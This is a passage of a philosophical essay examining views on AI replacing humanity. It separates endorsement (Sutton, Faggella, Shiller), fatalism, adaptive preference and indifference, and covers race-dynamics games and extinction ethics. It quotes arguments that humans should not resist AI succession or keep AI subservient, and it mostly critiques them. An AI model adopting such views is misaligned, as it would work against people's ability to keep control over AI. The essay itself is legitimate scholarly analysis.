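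People who want a worthy successor in this sense approve of humans losing control. The definition leaves open whether humans would survive. Faggella wrote in a message to the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". When a speaker named Carson told the New York symposium that AI could remain a tool, Faggella called him brave. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, another version of Samuel's article, reports that Faggella told Carson this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. But a person can reject permanent servitude for AI without wanting AI to rule, since humans and AIs might share power.

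A takeover that people fought, or merely resigned themselves to, would not meet the "gladly prefer" condition. It is less clear which qualities should make people glad. Scott Alexander would hand control to a godlike AI only after people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it was trying to do what they want. Faggella asks for power and wisdom, but wisdom is hard to test in a mind that might understand far more than its examiners. He treats the matter as open to debate, and in *Joscha Bach*, the last of six podcast interviews on the subject, he describes the series as an exploration of which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

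Of the four writers, Faggella most clearly makes his approval depend on the successor's quality. By his definition, a powerful AI without wisdom would fail the moral aim, so he has no reason to want it in charge. But he wouldn't necessarily delay all advanced AI until people could recognise a worthy one, because someone who cares about the aim might still build quickly and hope for the best, as Davis does.

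### Christiano's question

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. An unaligned AI, in his sense, isn't trying to do what its operators want, but its goals might still be worthwhile. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI.

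Suppose extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1. The gamble is then worth 0.9 (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1), so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. An AI worth 0.95 would qualify, even though Christiano would prefer an aligned AI if he could be sure of getting one. Someone can therefore call an AI a good successor without endorsing replacement. If another intelligent species might later flourish in our place, extinction would be worth more than 0, and a good successor would have to be better still.

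Christiano spent most of his time on alignment and considered good unaligned successors a plausible plan B. If forced to guess, he said, he would estimate that this plan could recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, though further thought might lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. Comparing these outcomes doesn't commit him to bringing any of them about.

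Christiano also criticised a view close to unconditional approval, held by many people, that we should be happy for our AI descendants "whatever they choose to do". These people concede that it would be bad for an AI to turn the universe into paper clips, but they don't think an AI would want something so dull. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, quotes Christiano's remark and thinks that people often make the opposite mistake. He suspects that many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, expect little value from unaligned AI because they picture a paper-clip maker or a mind with random preferences. His evidence is a poll he ran on Twitter, which is weak evidence of what AI would actually want. Even if he is right that effective altruists underestimate such futures, it doesn't follow that anyone should build an unaligned AI on purpose.

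Christiano and Shiller also look for different qualities in a successor. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experiences. Shiller's argument concerns how well the artificial creatures' own lives go. Someone who asks only whether a successor would be conscious and happy could approve of a blissful AI whose only ambition is to fill the galaxy with unconscious factories. The AI's own life might be excellent, but the future it created would contain almost nothing of value.

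### Is it a bias to favour humans?

Opponents of replacement can object that nothing is valuable unless it is valuable to someone. Many people alive today want human descendants to inherit the world, while an AI that nobody builds doesn't miss the life it might have had. On this view, humans can refuse to be replaced without first proving that they are happier or wiser than a possible successor.

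Some opponents of replacement claim that value is always value to someone. A conscious AI would be someone too, so the claim is decisive only against successors without experiences, which Shiller's argument doesn't support anyway. If opponents also say that we have no duties to anyone whose existence depends on our choices, they lose much of the case for limiting global warming. Most of them would want to keep that case, so they need another reason to put humans first.

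Partiality might give humans a reason to favour their own continuation, even if they don't claim to be better than AI. In the same way, a mother who feeds her own child before a stranger's doesn't have to believe that her child is worth more.

Shiller regards this as a bias. He says our attachment to our own existence leads us to favour our own species, much as people favour their own sex or race, and that we should do our best to set such biases aside. Davis makes the related point that carbon gives humans no special access to the meaning of life. These replies work well against someone who says an AI's suffering doesn't matter because the AI runs on silicon. But people who oppose racism don't ask one population to stop having children so that a happier one can use its land, so the replies work less well against someone who would treat conscious AIs decently but doesn't think humans should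 die out to make room for more of them.

Shiller could answer that he wouldn't force anyone to do anything, and that the choice is about which future creatures to create. But his argument also requires the harm to people now alive to be comparatively small. He considers that the last generation might feel despair and loneliness, and points out that they would have their artificial children for company. If the wish for humanity to continue also counts, billions of living people would be harmed, and his fifth premise might be false. He looks for a weighty justification for this wish and finds none. Yet we don't usually ask people to justify wanting grandchildren before we count their disappointment as a harm.

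People who defend partiality have to explain how far it extends. A parent may put her own child first, but there are limits to the harm she may do to other children for its sake. Defenders of partiality would likewise have to say how many excellent artificial lives humans could refuse to create in order to keep the planet for themselves. It is also unclear who counts as one of our own. A copied human mind, or an artificial child raised by people, might have a stronger claim to count than a human born ten thousand years from now.

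Endorsers need to explain who would decide whether AI replaces humans. Suppose that nine people in ten wanted humans to continue and one in ten would gladly hand the future to an AI that seemed worthy. Shiller wouldn't force the majority to stop having children, so humanity would probably continue. Faggella's test depends on what "you" would prefer, and the two groups would answer differently.

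## When is a prediction of replacement fatalism, and when has it become approval?

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly replace humans may also think people could prevent it. An economist might put the chance at 95% because she expects governments to do nothing, and add that a serious treaty would cut it to 10%. Her forecast depends on what governments do, whereas a fatalist would expect replacement even with the treaty.

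Speakers often signal a forecast with "unless", "by default" or "at this rate". "Inevitable" and "unstoppable" suggest fatalism, but people also use them loosely for anything very likely, as when a football fan calls defeat inevitable but still goes to the match to cheer. Asking what would make the prediction false helps to distinguish the two. A forecaster can name something people could do, while a fatalist can name nothing, or only an accident such as an asteroid strike.

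*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on predictions of long-term technological change, discusses a forecast that comes close to fatalism. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues that AI will inevitably transform society. According to the paper, his reasoning is nearly the same as the writer Vernor Vinge's earlier argument for a coming singularity. It holds that computer hardware has improved exponentially as part of a wider exponential growth of technology, that this growth will continue indefinitely, and that the result will be almost impossible to control. The paper objects that Suleyman treats technology as a giant "living out its own inevitable fate". His assumption that the growth will continue leaves out the people responsible for it. Hardware improved because companies kept paying for research and factories, so anyone who extends the trend is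 predicting that they will keep paying.

Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's arguments and used surveys of experts to estimate how AI would develop. An expert who gives a date in such a survey has usually allowed for what she expects people to do, so her answer is a forecast, however confident she is.

### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers knew how tempting it is to treat a true forecast as proof that effort is useless. In *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero sets out what Greek philosophers called the Idle Argument, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life:

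1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". If it has always been true that you will recover, calling a doctor still seems pointless. So a correct prediction is enough to make action seem futile. If it is true that AI will replace humans, a treaty seems pointless, and if it is false, a treaty seems unnecessary.

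Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he couldn't answer by denying the third step. He objected instead to the words "whether or not you call a doctor". He said that some events are simple, so that if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the actions that lead to them. If an oracle tells King Laius that he will have a son, it makes no sense to add that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, if you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor, and calling is not pointless.

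AI can't replace humans unless someone builds it, just as Oedipus couldn't have been born unless his parents had conceived him. If the Idle Argument, that action is pointless because the outcome is fated, were sound, it would apply to AI engineers as much as to campaigners. An engineer who accepted it would see no reason to keep writing code, but engineers go to work because they think the outcome depends on what they do.

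A fatalist about AI can't sensibly expect it to replace humans if everybody stops building it, so he has to believe that enough people will carry on whatever anyone else does to stop them. That is a claim about human behaviour, which we can test against evidence such as how well governments have restrained other technologies and how easily a secret project could escape inspectors.

Chrysippus's reply shows only that we can't infer from the truth of a forecast whether effort is useless. To find that out, we have to look at how the outcome would come about. The reply doesn't show that anyone can prevent replacement, since some patients die despite excellent doctors and some treaties fail.

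### "I cannot stop it" and "nobody can"

Suppose five companies are each within a few months of building a superintelligence. The head of any one of them can truthfully say that if her company stopped, superintelligence would be delayed by a few months at most. It doesn't follow that the delay would be that short if all five stopped.

Even if all five companies agreed to stop, they might be unable to restrain a sixth. A government might be able to restrain all six, and several governments acting together could do even more. A claim of powerlessness therefore needs to specify who is powerless, and someone is a fatalist only if they think that all these companies and governments together would fail.

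The AI company employee whom Teslo quoted in November 2026 didn't make clear who he thought was powerless. He told her that permanent human disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option for humanity once superintelligence existed. He added, in passing, that "we cannot stop" superintelligence "at this point". If "we" means humanity, he is a fatalist about losing control. If it means his colleagues, he has said only that they can't stop it, and he might welcome a government that could. Teslo heard resignation, as if the question of what humans would be for had "already been settled somewhere else and by someone else". But if someone had settled it, they could presumably have settled it differently. The first reading fits their conversation better, since he spoke about where humanity would go and mentioned no one who might intervene.

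His other words are more qualified than his tone suggests. "At this point" implies that people could once have stopped superintelligence, so he doesn't think the outcome was always certain. Saying that he cannot see another option is also weaker than saying that none exists. He told Teslo that he feared everyone might die, and if he is unsure whether humans will survive, he can't regard the whole future as settled.

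None of this amounts to approval, because he would still prefer humans to stay in control. Teslo quotes him at the start of her essay without the question that prompted him, so we can't tell whether he volunteered his preference or gave it because she asked. Either way, he stated it before making his prediction and didn't take it back afterwards.

### When the belief affects the outcome

A fatalist who says that nobody will hold back can help to make it true. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes pessimism about whether researchers can solve the technical problem of aligning AI from pessimism about whether people can collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe them out. He argues that undue pessimism about collective restraint is much more dangerous, because restraint depends on trust. A company or country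 that believes its rivals will race has less reason to hold back itself.

A simple game shows how this could work. Two companies must each decide whether to stop or race. Each gets 4 points if both stop, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it stops while the other races. Let *x* be the probability that one company assigns to the other stopping. Stopping is then worth 4*x* on average and racing is worth 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2*x* + 1, so stopping is better if *x* is more than one half. If each company puts the chance at 60%, both stop, and if each puts it at 40%, both race. Either way, their trust or distrust turns out to be justified, even though the only initial difference between the two cases was what they believed.

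The result depends on the points. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 4*x* + 1, which is more than the 4*x* from stopping, whatever the other company does. Both would race even if each were sure that the other would stop, so more trust wouldn't help. They would need something that changed the points, such as inspections and penalties.

Häggström and one of his readers disagreed over which kind of game the United States and China are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America should race towards AGI. Häggström thought Aschenbrenner was too sure that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back only if a clearly superior United States forced it to. The reader replied that a government may badly want to avoid destroying the world and still have stronger reasons to race, including fear of falling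 permanently behind. Häggström agreed that the incentives conflict, but argued that the result depends heavily on how the Party sees the problem, and that Aschenbrenner had no good grounds for assuming the Party would see it as he did.

If Häggström is right, a fatalist can predict the outcome correctly and be wrong about why it happens. In the first game, both companies race if they distrust each other, and a prediction that they will race then comes true. But they would have stopped if they had trusted each other, so it was never true that they would race whatever anyone did.

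He finds pessimism about alignment less harmful. He argues that researchers would keep working on the problem even if most people thought it hopeless, because the nature of intelligence is so interesting. He came to approve of Yudkowsky's bleak statements about alignment, since someone who has studied a problem for decades helps others by saying how hard he finds it. Yudkowsky became somewhat less pessimistic about collective restraint in early 2023, when public discussion of AI risk opened up. This suggests his earlier pessimism about restraint was a forecast, since he revised it when he saw people behaving differently.

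Häggström also complained that Aschenbrenner, like many people who write about the future, drifts between describing what will happen and saying what should happen. The reader had quoted Aschenbrenner's statement that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". Yet Aschenbrenner's report also recommends policies, and readers who accept its description can easily accept its recommendations too.

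### What Sutton predicts, judges and advises

Richard Sutton moves between prediction, judgement and advice more often than most people who talk about replacement. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes several consecutive sentences from *AI succession*, his 2023 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes other lines of his without dates. The transcript of Patel's 2025 interview with him includes the questions he was answering. The table sorts his statements by function.

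| When | Statement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | "succession to AI is inevitable" | Predicts |
| 2023 | AIs could "displace us from existence" | Predicts a possibility |
| 2023 | People should not fear succession | Advises on attitude |
| 2023 | People should not resist it | Advises on action |
| 2023 | People should embrace it and prepare for it | Advises on both |
| 2023 | Why would we want greater beings "kept subservient to us"? | Evaluates, in the form of a question |
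| 2025 | No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view | Describes the present |
| 2025 | Researchers will understand intelligence and go beyond the human level | Predicts |
| 2025 | The most intelligent things will gain resources and power | Predicts |
| 2025 | Succession could turn out well or badly | Predicts a range |
| 2025 | Designed intelligence is one of the four great stages of the universe | Describes and evaluates |
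| 2025 | People should be proud of giving rise to it | Evaluates and advises on attitude |
| 2025 | The present situation is "pretty bad" | Evaluates |
| 2025 | People should avoid feeling entitled to a good future because they were here first | Evaluates and advises on attitude |
| 2025 | It is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way | Evaluates |
| 2025 | Change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" | Evaluates and advises |

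We can't conclude "we should not resist succession" from "succession is inevitable" without a premise that connects them. One candidate is that people should never resist what they can't prevent, but few of us believe this. Every patient will die eventually, but doctors still resist death because they can delay it and make it less painful. A country that is certain to lose a war may fight on to get better terms. Resistance would be a mistake only if it required some sacrifice and achieved nothing, and we can't infer that from a prediction about the final outcome.

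Truthdig suggests that Sutton's advice rests on inevitability when it sums up his view as "Don't fight against it, because it cannot be stopped." The word "because" is Truthdig's. In Shanghai, Sutton followed his advice with a question about greater beings. His premise was that we have no good reason to want beings greater than ourselves to serve us.

Sutton's advice not to resist succession rests on the value judgement that we have no good reason to keep greater beings subservient. If that judgement is right, the advice would be just as sound even if humans could stop succession tomorrow. If it is wrong, the advice loses its support, even if succession is certain. The advice therefore belongs to his endorsement of succession, and his claim that succession is inevitable adds little to it.

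Sutton's premise is open to doubt. He calls the successors "greater" and then "more intelligent", as if these were the same, but a more intelligent being can be crueller or have no experiences. He also asks his audience to choose between AIs that serve people and AIs that succeed them, but people could decline to build either.

Reports of other talks by Sutton suggest further premises. At a 2023 event in Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position and suggested that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. The warning is partly moral and partly prudent, since someone might avoid oppressing a future ruler out of fear alone. In *The future of AI*, an undated summary of a talk, Sutton suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and adds that, if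 so, people should embrace it. Inevitability alone would give no more reason to embrace AI than to embrace an inevitable pandemic. The argument may instead depend on the phrase "big step", if Sutton thinks that whatever develops the universe is good.

Stoics such as Chrysippus also advised people to accept fate willingly. This advice made sense given their belief that a divine reason arranges the world for the best. In the interview with Patel, Sutton invites people to take "the point of view of the universe" and be proud of the transition to designed intelligence. But he doesn't claim that anything arranges the universe for the best, and he admits that succession could go badly. Someone who admits this needs another reason to embrace succession before knowing whether it will go well.

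When Patel pressed him on this point, Sutton said that he was open to change because the present situation was bad. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He added that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if we expected them to be Nazis, so calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle whether we should welcome them. Sutton answered that people should try to make the future good but recognise their limits, and that trying to impose one vision of the future on everyone leads to conflict. This argument for humility about grand plans counts equally against a company that builds humanity's successor and a government that forbids it.

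Sutton also told Patel that most people have little influence on events, giving the example that they don't decide who controls the atom bombs. That supports "I cannot stop it" but not "nobody can", because somebody does control the bombs.

### Does his argument show that succession is inevitable?

Sutton's case for inevitability begins with the political claim that no authority can speak for humanity, so nobody can stop all the researchers. This is true today, but it depends on what people do, and Sutton has campaigned to keep power over AI dispersed. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him at a talk in Singapore as saying that "we just have to resist the calls for centralised control". He fears that central authorities would abuse their power and become authoritarian.

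Sutton's claim that humanity has no unified authority is in some tension with his call to resist central control of AI. If central control is possible enough to need resisting, then the lack of a unified authority is partly a choice, and succession may depend on what people do. Sutton could reply that a government might do a lot of harm by trying to control AI and still fail to stop succession. This reply is consistent, but it needs evidence that no control, however broad, would work, and the absence of a world authority doesn't show that.

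Sutton predicts succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". The difference matters to people who would like their grandchildren to be enhanced but would hate to see a machine take their place. Someone could accept Sutton's full argument and still work to make sure that the successors are augmented humans. His predictions also have no deadline. "Eventually" might mean twenty years or a thousand, and even if succession is certain within a thousand years, people might be able to delay it beyond the lifetime of everyone now alive.

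Sutton's wish for voluntary change is harder to reconcile with the rest of his view. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and who stays gladly although he couldn't leave. An inevitable succession could be voluntary in this sense for people who want it, but it would be imposed on everyone else. If Sutton means that nobody should impose change on people, he has given those who don't want succession a reason to resist it.

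*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* calls Sutton's attitude "collaborationist", comparing him to people who helped an occupying power. The comparison obscures the difference between approval and fatalism, because some collaborators wanted the occupier to win, while others thought resistance was hopeless and tried to make the best of it. Sutton's question about greater beings puts him closer to the first group. His advice against resistance doesn't, since either group could have given it.

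### How resignation can turn into approval

Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This may only be realism. Suppose a programmer ranks human control first, rule by a benevolent AI second and extinction third. If she becomes convinced that human control is impossible, she will sensibly aim for a benevolent AI, and she may start calling it "the good outcome" even though her ranking hasn't changed. She endorses replacement only if she comes to feel that rule by AI would be at least as good as human control, so that she would turn down human control if offered it.

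AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers one explanation of how this might happen. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from 2025, he draws on a theory that treats the brain as a machine for making predictions. People feel uncomfortable when their beliefs pull against one another, and ideas that remove the discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. He lists five sources of discomfort about AI:

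- People who build AI want to be heroes, but most of them know the arguments that their work is dangerous.
- It is sad to think that machines will make human abilities and achievements obsolete.
- The thought of a catastrophe that ends everything of value is dreadful to live with.
- People want to be on the winning side of history, so they are drawn to whatever seems inevitable.
- Centuries of experience have taught them that technology improves life, which clashes with the warnings about AI.

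Believing that AI will replace us and that this is wonderful relieves all five, because the builder can see himself as a hero and what he feared as progress. Fatalism alone relieves only some of them. It may free him from blame, since he thinks his work makes no difference to the outcome, but it leaves him with the sadness and the dread. If Kulveit is right, a fatalist therefore has a motive to go further and approve. Kulveit says that approval is less common than other justifications, such as the thought that it is better for good people to build AGI first.

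The philosopher Jon Elster described a similar process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. Without noticing, the fox comes to want only what he can get. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, as the Stoics recommended, and from changing your mind because you have learned something. The fox's reasoning would be sound if he had tasted the grapes and found them sour.

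Two kinds of idea in Kulveit's essay could serve as sour grapes, since both narrow the gap between what a person wanted and what he now expects. One devalues humanity by dwelling on its cruelty and stupidity, as Dan Faggella does when he says that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The other makes the successor seem more valuable, for example by describing AIs as our children. Only the first matches the fable, in which the fox belittles the grapes he can't reach.

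Sutton's interview contains both kinds of idea. After declaring succession inevitable, he says that humanity's record is poor and that the coming transition is one of the great stages of the universe. That order doesn't show that his preferences have adapted, because people don't always state their beliefs in the order they formed them, and Patel's questions shaped the order here. Sutton also says that it feels like a choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, and he wonders how something people hold so strongly could be a choice. If he did choose his attitude, it is closer to the deliberate training that Elster distinguishes from adaptive preference.

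On Elster's account, an adaptive preference should weaken if the lost option becomes available again, as the fox's would if someone lowered the branch. To test for this, we could ask an engineer who approves of replacement to imagine that every government had agreed to stop superintelligence and that the agreement was working. If she felt relieved, her approval was probably resignation, but if she felt that something precious had been lost, it was probably sincere. The test isn't conclusive, because an imagined treaty may not feel real enough to revive an old preference, and she may not want to back down from approval she has expressed in public.

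Approval could spread through a whole society in the same way. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on how culture shapes belief, predicts that if humans lose power gradually, it will probably feel fine, because people will develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right. A poll of people living under AI rule might then find overwhelming support. We would have to decide whether to count their opinion or that of their grandparents, who had lived without AI rule. Their contentment would be genuine, and they might have learned things their grandparents didn't know. But if they would have been content with almost any outcome, their contentment would be poor evidence that the change was good.

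### Explaining a belief without refuting it

None of this shows that the people who approve of replacement are wrong. A man late for a train may persuade himself that a bridge is safe because he needs to cross it, and the bridge may still be safe. Kulveit says he won't examine whether successionist ideas are true, although he believes they are false and dangerous, and he keeps his objections for an appendix.

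His explanation does affect how much we should trust an endorser's word. If AI engineers would have come to approve of replacement whether or not it was good, their approval is no evidence of whether it is good, so we can't count it as expert testimony. But the explanation doesn't affect their arguments. Derek Shiller's case for replacement depends on claims about well-being, scarce resources and duties to future people, and someone who wants to reject it has to find a mistake in one of them.

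The same kind of explanation can also apply to people who fear AI. Someone convinced that humanity is doomed can find comfort in that belief, because bad news no longer surprises him and nobody can blame him for failing. If a comforting effect were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to discard many beliefs on every side.

Kulveit makes a testable claim. He expects the discomfort to be stronger in people socially closer to AGI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. If he is right, approval of replacement should be more common among AI developers than among equally well-informed outsiders, and should increase with time. But a survey that found more approval among developers wouldn't show that discomfort caused it, because people who already liked the idea might be more willing to take such jobs. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see whether they became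 resigned before they became enthusiastic.

### Fatalists who accelerate

Some people who think replacement is inevitable decide to hurry it along. Even if they can't affect whether it happens, they may still affect when it happens and who is responsible for it. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to begin it. They are fatalists about whether the revolution will come, but not about when it will come or who will lead it. The quoted sentence is about technology, and on its own it isn't a prediction that humans will be replaced.

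The "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, sometimes appeal to physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the laws of thermodynamics favour futures in which matter captures more energy, and that his movement should help speed this up. Even if the physics were right, it would show what is likely, not what deserves our help. Iron tends to rust, for example, but we paint bridges to prevent it. Verdon also needs the premise that whatever the universe favours is good. The *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", in an extract posted on Slashdot, identifies a similar judgement behind their descriptions of humanity's fate, and describes it as a version of "might makes right".

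Regret can lead to acceleration as well. In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, Wolf Tivy describes what he calls the doomer accelerationist, who works at a large AI laboratory, thinks the work will probably kill everyone and speeds it up anyway. On good days, such a person believes faster progress will help researchers learn to control AI. On bad days, he admits it won't, but can't think of anything else to do and hopes for the best. He is a fatalist only on the bad days, because on the good ones he thinks his work could save people. Tivy is describing people he has met, and he doesn't say how many there are.

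Tivy thinks the philosopher Nick Land may be right about the future. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future", and Tivy says he responds to the question of whether this should happen with indifference or approval. Tivy rejects both responses. He accuses accelerationists of calling the outcome inevitable in order to demoralise their opponents and leave them with nothing to do but embrace it. If people can't affect the outcome, he argues, they could just as well decide that it isn't their problem and get on with their lives. And if a superior species overpowers them, he would rather they fought to the end. Land and Tivy can agree about what is coming and still disagree about what to do, because predicting an outcome doesn't settle whether to welcome, ignore or resist it.

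We may learn more about a fatalist's attitude from whether he tries to hasten or delay replacement than from his prediction that it will happen. Suppose replacement will come in ten years if everyone hurries and in thirty if they don't. A fatalist who would prefer humans to stay in charge loses twenty years of what he values by hurrying, so he needs a reason that makes up for the loss. He might believe that his own company would build a kinder successor than its rivals would, or that AI would cure diseases in the meantime. If he has no such reason and still wants to hurry, he probably doesn't regret replacement as much as he says.

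## What counts as indifference, and what only looks like it?

Someone who neither hurries replacement nor tries to delay it may not mind whether humans or AIs inherit the world. But people who do mind, or would if they thought about it, can also seem indifferent. Suppose a pollster asks four people whether, in a thousand years, they would prefer there to be a civilisation run by humans or one in which AIs have replaced humanity, and all four say they have no preference.

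- A chemist has thought about both futures and considers them equally good.
- A judge has thought about them too, but he doesn't know how to weigh human friendships and traditions against discoveries that only AIs could make, so he has no ranking at all.
- A nurse has never considered the matter and wants to get to work.
- An engineer thinks machines will never be able to take humanity's place, and he sees no point in choosing.

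Only the chemist is indifferent. The judge can't compare the futures, so he hasn't concluded that they are equally good. The nurse might discover that she has a strong preference if she thought about it for ten minutes. The engineer, like Tegmark's techno-sceptics, doesn't believe AI will replace humans, and he might be horrified if new evidence changed his forecast. Silence is also hard to interpret. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, but that doesn't by itself show that he is indifferent.

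A person can also be indifferent by giving the matter no weight, but only if they understand it. We know only that the nurse was busy, so we can't yet call her indifferent. She would be indifferent if she read about replacement, realised that her grandchildren might live through it, and still didn't care.

### The small-improvement test

The chemist and the judge have thought equally hard and give the same answer, but their answers should differ if one future improves slightly. Suppose everyone in the human future had one fewer headache each year and nothing else changed. If the chemist really considers the original futures equal, she will now choose the human one. The judge will probably still be unable to choose, because fewer headaches don't help him weigh friendships against discoveries.

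If the human future and the AI future are equally good, and having fewer headaches would make the human future better, then the improved human future must also be better than the AI future. In the same way, a woman who is exactly as tall as her brother becomes taller than him when she puts on shoes. So someone who prefers the improved human future to the original, but still can't choose between the improved future and the AI future, never considered the original two equally good.

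The improvement has to be small, because a large one, such as an end to all disease, might settle the choice even for the judge. It also helps to try an equally small improvement on each future in turn. If someone chooses the human future when humans get fewer headaches, but doesn't choose the AI future when the AIs get a similar benefit, she probably already leaned towards humans.

Ignorance can look like an inability to compare. Someone might think that conscious AIs would be better successors than our own descendants and that unconscious ones would be worthless, but have no idea which kind we would get. Like the judge, she wouldn't let a headache decide the question. But she is a conditional endorser, because she would choose at once if we told her that the AIs would be conscious, whereas the judge still couldn't choose.

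The test can detect whether someone ranks the outcomes equally, but not whether he gives them any weight. A man who cares nothing about the distant future may agree that fewer headaches are better and choose the human future, then refuse to give up a cup of coffee to bring it about.

### Caring about the dying but not the absence

A person can be indifferent to whether any humans exist in a thousand years and still care intensely about the people alive today. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates these attitudes by distinguishing "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the absence of humans afterwards. Similarly, someone may dread dying painfully without dreading being dead.

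Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth within a week. Torres doubts that this will happen but uses the scenario to ask why it would be bad. Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be bad. They disagree about whether humanity's absence would make things worse. If *D* is the harm of Going Extinct and *L* is any further loss from Being Extinct, the total badness is *D* + *L*, and the three positions that Torres describes differ over *L*:

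- On equivalence views, *L* is zero. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about.
- On further-loss views, *L* is positive. Extinction also destroys something valuable, such as the lives of future people.
- On pro-extinctionist views, *L* is negative. Dying out may be terrible, but a world without humans would be better than one with them.

One argument for an equivalence view is that extinction leaves nobody to suffer from humanity's absence, and an event that harms no one isn't bad. Further-loss theorists reply that an event can be bad because of what it prevents. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because survivors could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on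 Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lifetimes of a century. Other further-loss theorists mourn scientific theories that nobody would finish, or jokes and songs that would vanish with the people who enjoyed them.

Pro-extinctionists usually appeal to human suffering or to the damage humans do to other species. Most would be appalled by Torres's murderous superintelligence. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it is wrong to have children, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. Some groups recommend killing everyone, but Torres describes them as a fringe.

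Torres changes the scenario to show how far these views diverge. The superintelligence now persuades everybody to stop having children, using good philosophical arguments and no coercion, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. Further-loss theorists would consider it a colossal tragedy. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

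An equivalence theorist who says "I don't mind whether there are humans in the future" is indifferent to humanity's absence, but she can still condemn the killing of eight billion people as the worst crime in history. She can also think it would be worse for its victims than an ordinary catastrophe, because they would lose the usual consolation that the world will go on. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and wants strong measures to prevent catastrophes. People who hold this view disagree only about an instant and painless extinction. Some think that death harms the person who dies even if she feels nothing, while others follow Epicurus in denying it.

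An equivalence theorist is indifferent to replacement only if nobody alive minds it. She can object if humans quietly fade away, as Moravec pictured, because the disappointment of living people who want grandchildren counts towards *D*. She should also object to AIs that let humans survive but oppress them.

Indifference to the human species can also sound like concern for it. According to Torres, Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that killed our whole species would not have caused human extinction, because it would be part of humanity. Someone who uses the word this way may call the killing a horrible catastrophe and still think that there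 would be no further loss if a worthy AI succeeded us, so *L* would be zero.

Someone who counts AIs as humanity and an equivalence theorist might both say they don't mind whether our species survives. To tell them apart, we could ask about a planet where nothing thinks or feels. The equivalence theorist should be no more troubled by this empty planet than by one full of AIs, provided nobody suffered in the process. The person who counts AIs as humanity would consider the empty planet a disaster.

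### How many people single out extinction?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that extinction needed to be prevented, with an average of 6.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 22% who said extinction would not be bad may have included some indifferent people, but also pro-extinctionists and people who pictured a peaceful end.

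Schubert and colleagues then adapted Parfit's comparison, describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% dying as worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. They classed people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

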